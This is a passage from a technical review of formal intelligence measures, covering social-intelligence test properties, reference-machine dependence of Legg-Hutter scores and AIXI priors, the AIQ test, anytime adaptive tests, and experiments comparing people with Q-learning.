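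The formula measures how much better a competent partner is than a random one, so a positive value doesn't prove that two agents are coordinating. Suppose the agents in the separate mazes always find their way out and a random agent never does. Success is worth 1 and failure −1, and both agents receive the average. Two successful agents earn 1 each together, but either earns 0 with a random partner, so the benefit is 0.5, as in the corridor. An agent that watched which side its partner preferred and then chose the same side would be better evidence of coordination, because it would also have action dependency.

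In larger teams, a single random partner can also ruin a task that requires everyone to work together, and comparing two agents at a time may miss the coordination. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo suggest extending the formula to the whole team in such cases.

They pair each tested agent with its best partner from the available co-players, then average the benefits across agents. This is a sensible way to test whether agents can gain from coordinating in a game, but it would be a poor way to score the agents, because one could do well by cooperating well with only one partner out of a hundred.

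Competitive anticipation uses a similar formula for agents in different teams, ½ · ( R₁(π₁, π₂) − R₁(π₁, random) ), and has a similar weakness. In matching pennies, an agent that always shows heads in slot 1 earns 1 against an opponent that also always shows heads and 0 against a random one. The benefit is 0.5, the most the game allows, although the agent hasn't anticipated anything.

### Practical requirements for a test

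A test must also discriminate between agents. In matching pennies with only random co-players, every agent averages 0, so the results are useless for comparing them. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo measure discrimination both within each line-up and in the overall averages. Suppose two agents take slot 1 in matching pennies, one always showing heads and the other always tails, and each faces equal numbers of always-heads and always-tails opponents. Their results differ against every opponent, so the test discriminates perfectly within each line-up, but both agents average 0, so it does not discriminate between them overall.

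Symmetry means that agents can exchange places without changing their results, so the tester needs to try each agent in only one slot. The prisoner's dilemma is symmetric, but matching pennies isn't, because the player in slot 1 always wins if both players always show tails. For team games, the definition requires teams of equal size and considers only exchanges that keep team-mates together. Two RoboCup teams can exchange sides, apart from who kicks off, but a goalkeeper cannot exchange places with a striker because different rules apply to the goalkeeper.

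The full definition may cover infinitely many environments, so any real test uses a sample of finite episodes. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo call a test reliable if its result is close to the agent's true score under the definition, and efficient if it reaches a reliable result quickly. They distinguish the weight of an episode from the probability of sampling it. A tester might often sample an episode because it is especially informative, but give it little weight in the score.

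The most important property has no formula. A test is valid if it measures all of the ability in question and nothing else.

### Five games

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo checked five well-known games against their list. They worked out most of the numbers formally for the three simpler games but only estimated them for Pac-Man and RoboCup, as the asterisks show. The second row of the table gives the range of reward dependency that remains when the tester picks co-players to make the minimum as high as possible.

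| | Matching pennies | Prisoner's dilemma | Predator-prey | Pac-Man | RoboCup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive (−1) to cooperative (1) | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 | slightly above 0* | 0* |
| Reward dependency, best co-players | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.46 to 1 | slightly above 0 to 1* | 0 to 1* |
| Cooperative anticipation | undefined | undefined | −1 to 1 | nearly −1 to 1* | nearly −1 to 1* |
| Bounded rewards | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
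| Symmetric | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Reliable | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Efficient | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Valid | no | no | no | no | no |

Of the five games, the prisoner's dilemma does best. Any tested agent will average at least 1/3 with a co-player that always cooperates and at most −1/3 with one that always defects, so its reward must depend on which of the two it plays with. Matching pennies does not guarantee this, since an agent that plays at random averages 0 against everyone. The prisoner's dilemma is also the only game of the five in which the players' behaviour, rather than the rules, determines whether their interests coincide or conflict.

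Action dependency can range from 0 to 1 in all five games, but in four of them no choice of co-players guarantees a value above 0, because the tested agent can always ignore the others. RoboCup is a slight exception, since a robot that another player has knocked over has to get up again. In any of the games, both action and reward dependency are 0 if all the co-players chosen behave identically.

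No game is a valid test of social intelligence. Matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma are too narrow, and neither has a team in which to cooperate. Specialised programs may also beat people at matching pennies without being socially intelligent. In predator-prey, the agents move for six turns on a four-by-four grid with obstacles. Three predators that work together adequately will always catch the prey, so greater ability makes no difference to the result. Pac-Man has the same problem once the ghosts cooperate well. RoboCup can challenge players of many levels, but it also tests a non-social skill, predicting the path of a ball.

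Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo would build a better test with several teams of at least two agents each. The agents would affect one another's rewards and, to some extent, one another's available actions. The test would use varied spaces and avoid games in which every capable agent soon settles on the same moves. To let agents communicate, they propose extra actions that other agents can observe immediately and that the agents could learn to use as signals, because any particular language or protocol would favour the agents that know it.

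### Selecting for cooperation

The Darwin-Wallace distribution selects agents by their individual success, since an agent's chance of dying depends on R, the mean of its own rewards. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues mention that letting a group share rewards without limit can encourage cooperation without changing this rule. Agents then don't have to compete for a reward, because it remains available to the others after one of them collects it.

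Insa-Cabrera and colleagues describe a space of connected cells in which agents collect rewards. When two agents enter a cell with a reward of 0.6, each gets 0.3. If the reward were shareable, each would get 0.6. Shareable rewards remove a reason for agents to get in each other's way, but they don't give agents a reason to help, because each can collect the whole reward alone and its survival need not depend on the others. They would favour cooperation if several agents were needed to obtain them, for example by standing in different cells to release a reward.

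The other approach is to make survival depend on the success of a team. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues put all the rewards "in the same bag", so that it makes no difference who collects them, and they use teams to create settings between pure competition and pure cooperation. They do this to study agents' performance, and they don't build it into the selection rule. Neither they nor Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give the following version, which combines the two ideas:

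d = δ(1 − S)/2 + ε, where S = (1 − λ)R + λT

T is the mean reward of the agent's team, and λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much the team's reward counts. When λ = 0, the rule is the same as the original.

Suppose agents play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs, each pair counts as a team, δ is 0.5 and ε is 0.1. With steady rewards, an agent's chance of dying at each step would be:

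| Pair | Own reward only (λ = 0) | Team reward only (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 0.27 each | 0.27 each |
| One of each | cooperator 0.60, defector 0.10 | 0.35 each |
| Two defectors | 0.43 each | 0.43 each |

If the agents change partners at random, the original rule favours defectors. Once average rewards have settled, a defector's chance of dying is lower than a cooperator's by 1/6, whatever the proportion of cooperators. When only the pair's reward counts, the cooperator's chance is lower by 1/12. The two effects balance at λ = 2/3, so in this example selection favours cooperation only if the pair's reward has more than two-thirds of the weight.

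Team size also matters, because if all the agents in an environment form one team and λ is 1, they all have the same chance of dying, even those that contribute nothing. Selection could then favour cooperation only by acting between groups, which would require running many groups at once and taking most of the replacements from the successful ones. Another solution would be to reward agents for their contributions. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo mention the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a group's gains according to each member's contribution, but they chose to keep rewards equal within a team.

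To measure cooperation, a test also has to change how it scores the tested agent, even if it has a rule that produces cooperative co-players. If the score were still the agent's own reward, an agent that defected against co-players that always cooperate would get the highest possible score. The score could instead be, for example, the joint welfare of all the agents in the environment.

### Social and general intelligence

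Formally, individual and cooperative ability can each be a special case of the other. If every environment has only one slot for an agent, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's formula becomes an average over solitary tasks, like an ordinary measure of general intelligence. Conversely, Legg and Hutter's set of environments already includes every computable game, with every computable group of co-players as part of the environment.

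Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo ask whether social intelligence can be fully separated from general intelligence. They answer that the difference depends on the choice of environments, co-players and weights. To measure something distinct from general intelligence, they would remove the cases where general intelligence is enough and those where no intelligence helps. In the remaining cases, an agent would do better by understanding or influencing what others do. The dependency and anticipation properties are meant to identify these cases.

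Cooperative ability is difficult to measure separately from other abilities. Any game that takes place in a space also tests spatial ability, and Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo doubt that anyone could calculate how much spatial ability contributes to the score and subtract it. They suggest looking for games that require no other skills, or using such a wide variety of games that the effects of other skills even out.

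Simple co-players also make the distinction less clear. In the two-game test, the agent that learned the best replies came first with both sets of co-players, without having to identify them as agents. Discovering that an opponent always shows tails is the same problem as discovering that a coin has tails on both sides. More sophisticated co-players would make the problem harder, but not necessarily different in kind. For AIXI, which considers every computable environment, a computable co-player is another part of the environment to predict.

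The distinction is more plausible for agents with limited resources, which may be much better at predicting some things than others. Herrmann and colleagues found, for example, that children and chimpanzees did equally well on physical tasks but not on social ones. The 2014 paper analyses games and reports no comparable experiment with machines. Such an experiment would need systems that perform equally well alone but differ consistently when other agents are present, across many games and co-players.

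## Whether the choice of reference machine decides the ranking

The choice of reference machine can reverse the order of two agents under Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, even though a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity suggests that the choice hardly matters. Once someone has chosen a machine, program length fixes all the weights in their formula, whereas Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo leave every weight in theirs to the tester.

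### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Take two universal machines, U and V. Because V is universal, some program makes it behave exactly like U. Programmers call such a program an interpreter. Any program for U will run on V if the interpreter comes first, so if the interpreter is c bits long, every string x satisfies

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c

An interpreter in the other direction gives a similar limit. Together, the two limits prove the invariance theorem, that the two complexities of a string never differ by more than the length of the longer interpreter. That length depends on the machines but not on the string.

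Changing the reference machine changes a string's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which is often too small to matter. If the complexity is a million bits, ten more make no practical difference. The change also has a limited effect on prediction. A predictor that uses the universal prior makes a limited number of errors on any computable sequence of bits, and the limit is proportional to the sequence's complexity. Therefore, as Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant, however long the sequence continues.

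The weights in Legg and Hutter's measure are much more sensitive, because complexity is in the exponent. A difference of 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of up to 1,024, and a difference of 100 bits can change it by a factor with 31 digits. If neither interpreter is longer than c bits, the theorem guarantees only that

Υ_U(π) / 2ᶜ ≤ Υ_V(π) ≤ 2ᶜ · Υ_U(π)

With c = 10, an agent that scores 0.094 on one machine could score from about 0.00009 to the maximum of 1 on the other. Two agents are certain to keep their order only if one's score is more than about a million times the other's.

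### A ranking reversed by one new instruction

The generalist scored 0.6 in each of two simple environments, while the specialist succeeded only in an environment of 20 bits. This gave the generalist about 98,000 times the specialist's score. Suppose a tester changes the reference machine. When the new machine receives the one-bit program "0", it runs the specialist's environment. When a program begins with "1", the machine drops that bit and runs the rest as the old machine would. It can still run every old program with one extra bit in front, so it is universal too.

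| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the 3-bit environment | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Weight of the 5-bit environment | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| Weight of the 20-bit environment | 1/1,048,576 | 1/2 |
| Generalist's score | about 0.094 | about 0.047 |
| Specialist's score | about 0.000001 | 0.5 |

Neither agent has changed, but the specialist now scores more than ten times as high as the generalist. The invariance theorem still holds, because no environment's complexity has risen by more than 1 bit or fallen by more than 19. The tester's change is equivalent to adding just one built-in command to a programming language.

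Hibbard had proved a more general result in 2008. His machine runs any environment the tester chooses on the program "1". It runs the original machine's programs only when they are preceded by n + 1 zeros, and programs that begin with one to n zeros produce nothing. An agent's score is then half its value in the chosen environment, plus a total of less than 2⁻ⁿ from all the others. With n = 10, the others add less than a thousandth. If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue scores close to 0.5 and easily outranks the simple table learner that Legg and Hutter placed above it.

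Hibbard adds that on every machine, a finite number of environments determine all but an arbitrarily small part of the score. Choosing a machine therefore means choosing which few environments matter.

### How a prior can stop AIXI from exploring

The choice of reference machine also affects agents that use program length to form their expectations. AIXI starts from a universal prior, and Leike and Hutter prove that it may never overcome a bad prior through experience.

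They begin with any computable policy, however foolish. They then define an environment, ν (nu), that behaves normally as long as the agent follows this policy. The first time the agent does anything else, it goes to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever. The new prior mixes ν with ξ, the lottery over all computable environments:

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. It still counts as universal because every computable environment keeps some weight.

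If ε is 0.01, AIXI is about 99% confident that it is in ν. While it follows the policy, ν and ξ predict exactly the same observations and rewards, so nothing it sees can lower that confidence. It is 99% sure that departing from the policy would earn it nothing, so it would expect less than 0.01 of the maximum future reward from doing so. It therefore never explores as long as it expects more than 0.01 of that maximum from following the policy.

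For example, suppose AIXI earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI then keeps earning a third of the possible reward, although random guessing would earn half. In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI keep pulling a bad slot machine that pays out occasionally. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes accurately, but it never finds out what other actions would have led to.

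The problem does not arise for an agent that maximizes only the next reward, because a later hell does not affect its choices. In that case, AIXI does succeed at predicting sequences. The problem also disappears in a class of environments where no mistake is permanent, provided the agent looks further and further ahead.

Leike and Hutter's other construction makes AIXI indifferent between all its actions over a lifetime of fixed length. In the simplest case, the agent presses one of two buttons and its life ends. Every program on the new machine starts with an extra bit, which determines whether the machine swaps the buttons before running the rest. Both values of the bit have the same weight, so both buttons have the same expected reward. A lifetime of m rounds needs m such bits. Every agent then gets the same score.

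Adding deliberate exploration can overcome a dogmatic prior. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent explores enough that its average shortfall from the best available value approaches zero in every computable environment, whichever reference machine is used. But it has to take actions it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, because no agent could do better from there.

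### The range of scores

Leike and Hutter apply these results to a close variant of universal intelligence that discounts rewards and covers a slightly larger set of environments. No agent can score exactly 0 or 1, because the set includes both hell and a "heaven" that always gives a reward of 1. Computable agents can come arbitrarily close to any achievable score by using finite tables like the one that imitates AIXI.

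The gaps between scores can be large. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an environment with 99.9% of the weight sends the agent to heaven or hell depending on its first action, so every agent scores either below 0.001 or above 0.999.

A similar environment can give AIXI a low score. If we know the first action of an AIXI built on one machine, we can define a second machine that gives 99% of the weight to an environment where this action leads to the lowest reward forever and any other action leads to the highest. Under the second machine, that AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99, whatever it does afterwards. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a machine that brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

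Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of reference machine. Their results undermine Legg and Hutter's argument that the highest score must indicate great power because AIXI, the agent that achieves it, is so capable. Without further assumptions about the machine, AIXI may fail even at simple prediction and bandit problems.

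Calling the measure subjective can suggest more disagreement than the theorems establish. Once a tester has fixed the reference machine, every agent has a definite score that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The theorems prove that bad machines exist, but they don't show how often switching between machines that people would actually choose would change the ranking of agents that people would actually build. They do show that Υ is not an absolute scale in the sense Legg and Hutter wanted, because a score is meaningful only relative to a specified machine.

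### Small and natural machines

An obvious reply is to exclude contrived machines, but Leike and Hutter know of no satisfactory definition of a "natural" one. They agree that their own machines are unnatural. On the one that makes AIXI indifferent, for instance, every program is longer than the agent's lifetime. Legg and Hutter had already discussed limiting the machine's complexity, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* mentions choosing the universal machine with the fewest states.

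In 2010, Markus Müller looked for a way to weight the universal machines themselves. He imagined a process that moves from one machine to another, with moves that need shorter interpreters being more likely. A stable distribution for this process would have shown which machines are simplest overall, but Müller proved that none exists.

Another possibility is to accept only machines with short interpreters to and from some standard machine. This would exclude the most extreme choices, but it could still admit a dogmatic machine. With ε = 0.01, such a machine can run any ordinary program with about 7 extra bits. The interpreter in the other direction has to describe the standard machine, ε and the favoured policy, but a policy of doing nothing has a very short description. Someone would also have to choose the standard machine, so the problem of choosing a machine would remain.

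Alexander's *Extended subdomains* gives a looser criterion. Given a program for a highly intelligent agent, someone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the whole program. Alexander assumes that in natural languages, whose meaning doesn't depend on a known intelligent agent, programs for such agents make up a negligible share of the programs of any length. This is plausible, but it means that capable co-players are very rare on a natural machine. A tester who wants the universal prior to resemble the Darwin-Wallace distribution therefore needs a machine that is unnatural in this sense.

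Alexander would instead let a test query what the agent being tested would do in any situation. A test in which the agent plays a game with a copy of itself then takes little more code than the game alone, and the language favours no particular agent in advance.

Hibbard prefers a less abstract machine. He would write environments in an ordinary programming language, with limits on program length and memory, and represent actions and observations as numbers. Short programs would then often respond to similar actions in similar ways, as the physical world does, so similarity to earlier situations would be a useful guide. This reason for choosing a machine may convince someone who wants to measure success in a world like this one, but not someone who wants a measure independent of any particular world.

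### Symmetry and practice

A tester can remove one kind of bias by pairing every environment with an equally weighted version whose rewards are reversed, as Legg and Veness did. Every agent that ignores what it observes, including one that does nothing, then gets the same score as the random agent, whichever reference machine is used.

Including a reversed version of each environment helps less against specialists. Suppose the program "00" runs the specialist's environment and "01" runs its reversed version, so that each has a weight of 1/4. If the specialist only repeats a memorised sequence of moves, it gets 1 in the first version and 0 in the second. These environments then add 0.25 to its score, the same as for any other agent that ignores its observations. But if it can work out from its first reward which version it is in, it may get nearly 1 in both, which adds almost 0.5, so the machine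 still favours agents that know this one subject.

Legg and Veness expect very powerful agents such as AIXI to score highly on any reference machine if they can first train on samples from the test, as Legg and Hutter had suggested. For example, an agent that has seen several first actions lead to hell or heaven has a chance to learn which to choose. Legg and Veness think the choice of machine remains important for more limited agents. Training may not help an agent with a dogmatic prior if the prior stops it from exploring during training.

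### Environments as voters

A more radical reply is to drop numerical weights. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, compares two deterministic agents by holding an imaginary election in which the environments vote. Each environment votes for the agent that collects more total reward in it, or for a tie if the totals are equal. The size of the difference doesn't count, which Alexander defends by pointing out that every environment has a counterpart that is identical except that its rewards are 10,000 times as large.

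Arrow's impossibility theorem is an obstacle to this approach when there are finitely many voters. It shows that if a voting rule respects unanimous preferences and decides between any two candidates only by how voters rank those two, then one voter is a dictator. Here, a dictator would be a single environment that decides every comparison. But there are infinitely many environments, and rules without a dictator exist when there are infinitely many voters.

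These rules use a mathematical object called a free ultrafilter, which sorts all possible groups of environments into winning and losing ones:

- Of any group and the group of all the other environments, exactly one wins.
- A winning group still wins if more environments join it.
- The environments that belong to both of two winning groups also form a winning group.
- No single environment wins on its own.

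It follows that no finite group of environments can win. One agent is more intelligent than another if the environments where it earns more reward form a winning group. This order is consistent, because if A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A ranks above C.

This prevents a few simple environments from dominating. For example, the generalist and the specialist get different rewards in only three environments. If each environment appears once on the list of voters, the environments where they tie outvote those three, and the two agents are equally intelligent under every free ultrafilter, whatever instruction is added.

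However, the tester now has to choose an ultrafilter. Suppose one agent earns more in all the even-numbered environments on the list and another earns more in all the odd-numbered ones. The even numbers are a winning group under some free ultrafilters and the odd numbers are under others, so either agent can come first. Alexander accepts this and suggests that different electorates might measure different types of intelligence. Mathematicians have also proved that nobody can give an explicit example of a free ultrafilter, so his comparisons can't be used to test actual agents.

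The comparisons also don't reward versatility. Alexander describes a "team", an agent that waits until two others would act differently and then follows one of them, depending on what it has observed. He proves that under any ultrafilter, the team is exactly as intelligent as one of its members. A team that always followed whichever member did better in the current environment would therefore be no more intelligent than the more intelligent member, although it could earn more reward than either in infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter's sum would include the extra reward from all those environments.

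### The AIQ test

Experiments can show whether the choice of reference machine changes the ranking of agents that people have built. The main one is Legg and Veness's Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) test, which uses randomly generated programs. Their reference machine is BF, a tiny programming language with eight commands for moving along a tape, changing the current symbol, reading, writing and repeating. They added a command that writes a random symbol so that environments could involve chance.

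In each round, the program can read the agent's latest and earlier actions. The first symbol it writes is the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the next is the observation. It may take at most 1,000 steps per round, and about 90% of programs stay within this limit.

Since random generation already favours short programs, an agent's estimated score is a plain average over N sampled programs:

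estimated Υ(π) = (1/N) · (total reward in trial 1 + … + total reward in trial N)

This avoids a lot of computation. The C-test needed more than 2 trillion program runs to find the complexity of a program with 15 symbols. With AIQ, however, the tester knows the length of only one program for each environment, and a shorter one may exist.

Legg and Veness ran most of the agents on 10,000 sampled programs in each test, with settings they had tuned for the best results. The agents ranked in the expected order in the longest trials. Legg and Veness then varied the reference machine by using 2, 10 and 20 tape symbols instead of 5, lengthening the observations, swapping the positions of observation and reward, and allowing more computing time. Agents learned more slowly when there were more possible actions and observations, but the results were otherwise much the same.

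Legg and Veness take this as a sign that a simple, natural machine gives sensible results, and note that BF was the first and only one they tried. The evidence is encouraging, but it is limited because all the variations were small changes to a single language. They provide little evidence about the ranking under a very different one. Most reasonable machines would probably also produce the same order, since several of the agents were refinements of simpler ones. The choice of machine matters most when agents have different strengths, as the generalist and the specialist do, but the experiment included no agent specialised in a particular kind of environment.

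*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018) later repeated the experiment. Its results matched the originals well for the four simpler learning agents but differed for MC-AIXI. Changing the range of observations made no qualitative difference, but changing the range of actions seemed to have some effect, contrary to the original report. Vadinský considers the test reliable overall, though dependent on the reference machine and sensitive to its settings. His review from the same year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, still judged AIQ the most suitable candidate for a practical test.

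*Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) applied AIQ to two deep reinforcement learning methods, which train neural networks by reward. Given enough training, both reached about the same maximum score as classical Q-learning, but with short training the differences were large. Trial length can therefore affect a comparison even when the reference machine stays the same. Like the original experiment, this one used BF with five symbols, so it does not show whether the results would hold in another language.

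Researchers are still looking for an objective scale. Pereyda (2025) proposes an Artificial Intelligence Quotient, a different measure with the same abbreviation, which arranges test domains by complexity and dissimilarity. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues test leading AI models on compression and prediction. They argue that algorithmic information theory, the field that studies Kolmogorov complexity, can provide a metric that doesn't depend on human questions. The theory's general principles hold on every universal machine, but anyone who calculates a score from program lengths still has to specify the programming language.

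## Whether one average over environments is the right summary

Even with an agreed reference machine, Legg and Hutter's formula combines an agent's results in infinitely many environments into one number, and a few very simple environments contribute most of that number. For example, two agents might be tested in three environments with complexities of 3, 5 and 20 bits. One follows a fixed rule that happens to be perfect in the two simpler environments and useless in the third. The other has to learn what to do, so it loses a tenth of the reward in the simpler environments, but it earns the full reward in the complex one.

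| Complexity | Weight | Fixed rule's value | Learner's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 20 bits | 1/1,048,576 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | about 0.156 | about 0.141 |

The fixed rule scores higher, although only the learner can cope with all three environments. To match the rule's score, the learner would have to master 16,384 different 20-bit environments in which the rule earned nothing.

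### The defence of simple environments

The example favours the rule because it leaves out simple environments where the rule fails. If a short program rewards button A, a slightly longer one can reward button B. Suppose the test also includes reversed versions of the two simpler environments, and these versions have complexities of 4 and 6 bits. The rule earns nothing in them, so its score stays at 0.156, while the learner earns 0.9 in each and its score rises to 0.211. Legg and Hutter similarly rank a simple learner above Deep Blue because the learner can exploit regularities almost everywhere.

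They also argue that a high Υ matters whether or not anyone calls it intelligence. An agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones, so it would be a powerful and flexible technology.

This defence works when a learner is compared with an agent that follows fixed rules. It is weaker when both agents learn, and one is slightly better at simple things while the other is far better at complex ones. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) doubt that an agent which solves every problem below 20 bits of complexity and none above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well at all levels. A genius who was not very good at simple things would score badly.

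They estimate that the 16 or so environments of at most 4 bits have about 95% of the weight. The estimate is loose, since 16 prefix-free programs that short would all have to be exactly 4 bits long and would have all the weight. But if there were one environment at each length from 1 bit upwards, the first four would have about 94%, so a few short environments would still have most of the weight.

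Hibbard proposed leaving out environments below a minimum complexity. A minimum of 6 bits would remove the two simpler environments from the first example, and the learner would win easily. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe agree that a minimum would also make the score depend less on the reference machine. But they object that the minimum is hard to choose, that agents of low intelligence need simple environments to show any ability, and that complex environments take longer to give a reliable result. The halving would also continue above the minimum, so the simplest remaining environments would still dominate the score.

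The weights could instead shrink more slowly. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention a method by Chris Wallace, a computer scientist, for making weights decay very slowly while adding up to 1. As a simple illustration, the environment in position j on a list could have the weight 1/(j(j + 1)). The thousandth environment would then have a weight of about a millionth, compared with about 10⁻³⁰¹ if each weight were half the one before. The first ten environments would still have 91% of the total weight.

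### Complexity and difficulty

Giving complex environments more weight would help only if they were difficult, and many are not. Legg and Hutter's example is a complex environment that always gives the maximum reward. They suggest that a problem is difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. But they still weight environments by complexity, because Occam's razor applies to an agent's model of its environment. A model can be wrong about everything that doesn't affect the reward and still lead to the best actions. If the measure is meant to favor agents that use Occam's razor correctly, its weights have to depend on the complexity of the whole environment.

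Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give three further cases in which high complexity need not mean much difficulty:

- An environment follows no pattern for 1,000 rounds and then repeats those rounds forever. Its program has to store all 1,000, but an agent with a big memory can simply wait for the repetition.
- An environment does the same thing in every round except rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when a complicated formula determines what happens. Only ten of the first 1,000 rounds are hard.
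- An environment has a complex part that the agent can reach only by one exact sequence of actions. If there are two possible actions and the sequence has ten steps, an agent acting at random will miss it 1,023 times out of 1,024.

They conclude that a difficult environment must have high complexity and that an environment with low complexity will always look simple. The second claim is doubtful because, as they mention in a footnote, a simple program can output the digits of π. An environment that rewarded the agent for guessing the next digit would therefore have low complexity but look random to most agents.

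Chess is a more familiar problem for both accounts. Its rules are fairly short. A short program could play it perfectly by checking every possible continuation, so chess would not count as difficult under Legg and Hutter's suggestion either. It is difficult in practice because the search takes far too long, and K does not measure running time.

### A test that adapts to the agent

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed letting an agent's results determine the complexity of the environments it faces. They call this an anytime test because the tester can stop at any moment and get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The test differs from Legg and Hutter's measure in its rewards, its choice of environments, its measure of complexity and its treatment of time.

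Rewards range from −1 to 1, and every environment must be balanced, meaning that an agent acting at random has an expected total reward of 0. In one example, a robot sees a white ball and a black ball in two of three cells and presses one of three buttons to choose a cell. The white ball's cell gives a reward of 1, the black ball's gives −1, and the empty cell gives 0. The balls appear in four arrangements with equal probability. A robot that always presses the first button averages 1/2, one that always presses the second or always presses the third averages −1/4, and one that presses at random averages 0. A robot that looked for the white ball and chose its cell would average 1.

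The score in each environment is the average reward per round, with no cap on the total. If the total could never exceed 1, the average over 1,000 rounds could never exceed 0.001. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe add that a cap tends to concentrate reward in the early rounds, so agents have to earn it before they have had time to learn. Legg and Veness later made similar changes in AIQ.

The environments must also be sensitive to the agent's actions. Whatever the agent has done so far, at least two ways of continuing must lead to different total rewards within a fixed number of rounds. This excludes environments with constant rewards, which cannot distinguish between agents. It also excludes the "hell" that Leike and Hutter used to mislead AIXI. An agent can still make an irreversible mistake, as long as its later actions still affect its reward. Draughts fails the condition, because a player can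 reach a position in which every move loses. A tester could fix this by giving more points for losing in 45 moves than for losing in 25.

Complexity has to be computable, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe adapt Levin's Kt. For an environment μ observed over n rounds, they define

Ktmax(μ, n) = min { length of p + log(longest response time of p in n rounds) : U(p) = μ }

This counts the slowest single response, not the total running time, because a test is impractical if the next observation takes hours to arrive.

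The agent's own speed is harder to handle. If the test simply added up rewards over a fixed time, a very fast agent that was slightly better than random would do very well. Taking the average solves this but creates another loophole, since an agent could act at random until its average was positive and then stop. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore count only the first n* rewards:

n* = n · t / τ, rounded down

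Here n is the number of actions the agent completed, t is the time of its last action, and τ (tau) is the time allowed. An agent that takes 100 actions in the first 10 seconds of a 100-second session and then stops is scored only on its first ten rewards. If it stops after one lucky action, that reward doesn't count.

The full test starts with a complexity level, ξ, of 1 and a session of one microsecond. It then repeats these steps:

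1. Pick an unused environment whose complexity lies between ξ − 1 and ξ. If none is left, raise ξ by 1.
2. Run the agent in it until the session ends, and record its average reward R.
3. Change ξ to ξ + ξR/2.
4. Make the next session half as long again.

An agent at level 12 that earns the maximum reward moves to level 18, and one that earns the minimum drops to level 6. Because the size of the drop depends on the size of the loss, an agent can't return to easy environments without substantial losses. The score is the average of R over all the environments so far.

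Starting at a microsecond wastes little time, since the first 35 sessions each last less than a second and take about three seconds in total. But nearly all of them would end before a person could make a first move, and each of these would add a 0 to the person's average. If the person then earned 0.5 in each of the next ten environments, their score after almost three minutes would be 5/45, or about 0.11, while a program fast enough to earn 0.5 from the start would have 0.5. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe intend speed to count heavily in short tests and less in long ones.

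A more serious weakness is that the score leaves out the level an agent reaches. Suppose two agents earn 0.5 in every environment as they climb, until one settles near level 10 and the other near level 40, where their gains and losses cancel out. The first takes 11 environments to reach its level and the second takes 17. After 100 environments their scores would be 0.055 and 0.085, and after 1,000 they would be a tenth of that, although one agent handles far more complex environments than the other. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect an intelligent agent's score to stay above 0 however long the test runs, because the sessions keep growing and complex environments contain many simple patterns. They had not yet confirmed this for Ktmax. They treat the record of results at each level as extra information rather than as another measure of intelligence, although it would distinguish these two agents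 much better.

### People against Q-learning

Λone (lambda one) is a simplified prototype in which a player and two characters, Good and Evil, move between cells joined by arrows. Good and Evil repeat the same sequence of moves from different starting cells. The player earns a reward by landing on Good's cell and loses one by landing on Evil's. A player who works out the pattern can keep meeting Good and avoiding Evil.

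Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011), in *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, first ran four programs in environments of this kind for 10,000 rounds each. One moved at random. A "follower" stepped onto Good's cell whenever it was next to it. An "oracle" had the unfair advantage of knowing where Good would go next. The fourth, Q-learning, learned by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. In one eight-cell environment, the random program averaged 0, the follower almost 0.5, Q-learning about 0.625 and the oracle about 0.83.

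Across 300 environments, only Q-learning did clearly worse as complexity increased. The researchers take this as evidence that their measure captures the difficulty of a task. But more complex environments were no harder for the follower or the oracle, probably because neither had to learn Good's pattern. Difficulty therefore depends on what the agent already knows or can see, so no measure of the environment alone can fully capture it.

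Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, then gave the test to 20 people from a university department, aged between 20 and 50, and to Q-learning. Each test consisted of seven environments with three to nine cells. The smallest lasted 20 rounds and the largest 80, which made 350 rounds in all, or about 20 minutes for a person. The people saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, with no skull and crossbones to give Evil away, and had to discover which character was which. The results were close:

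| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
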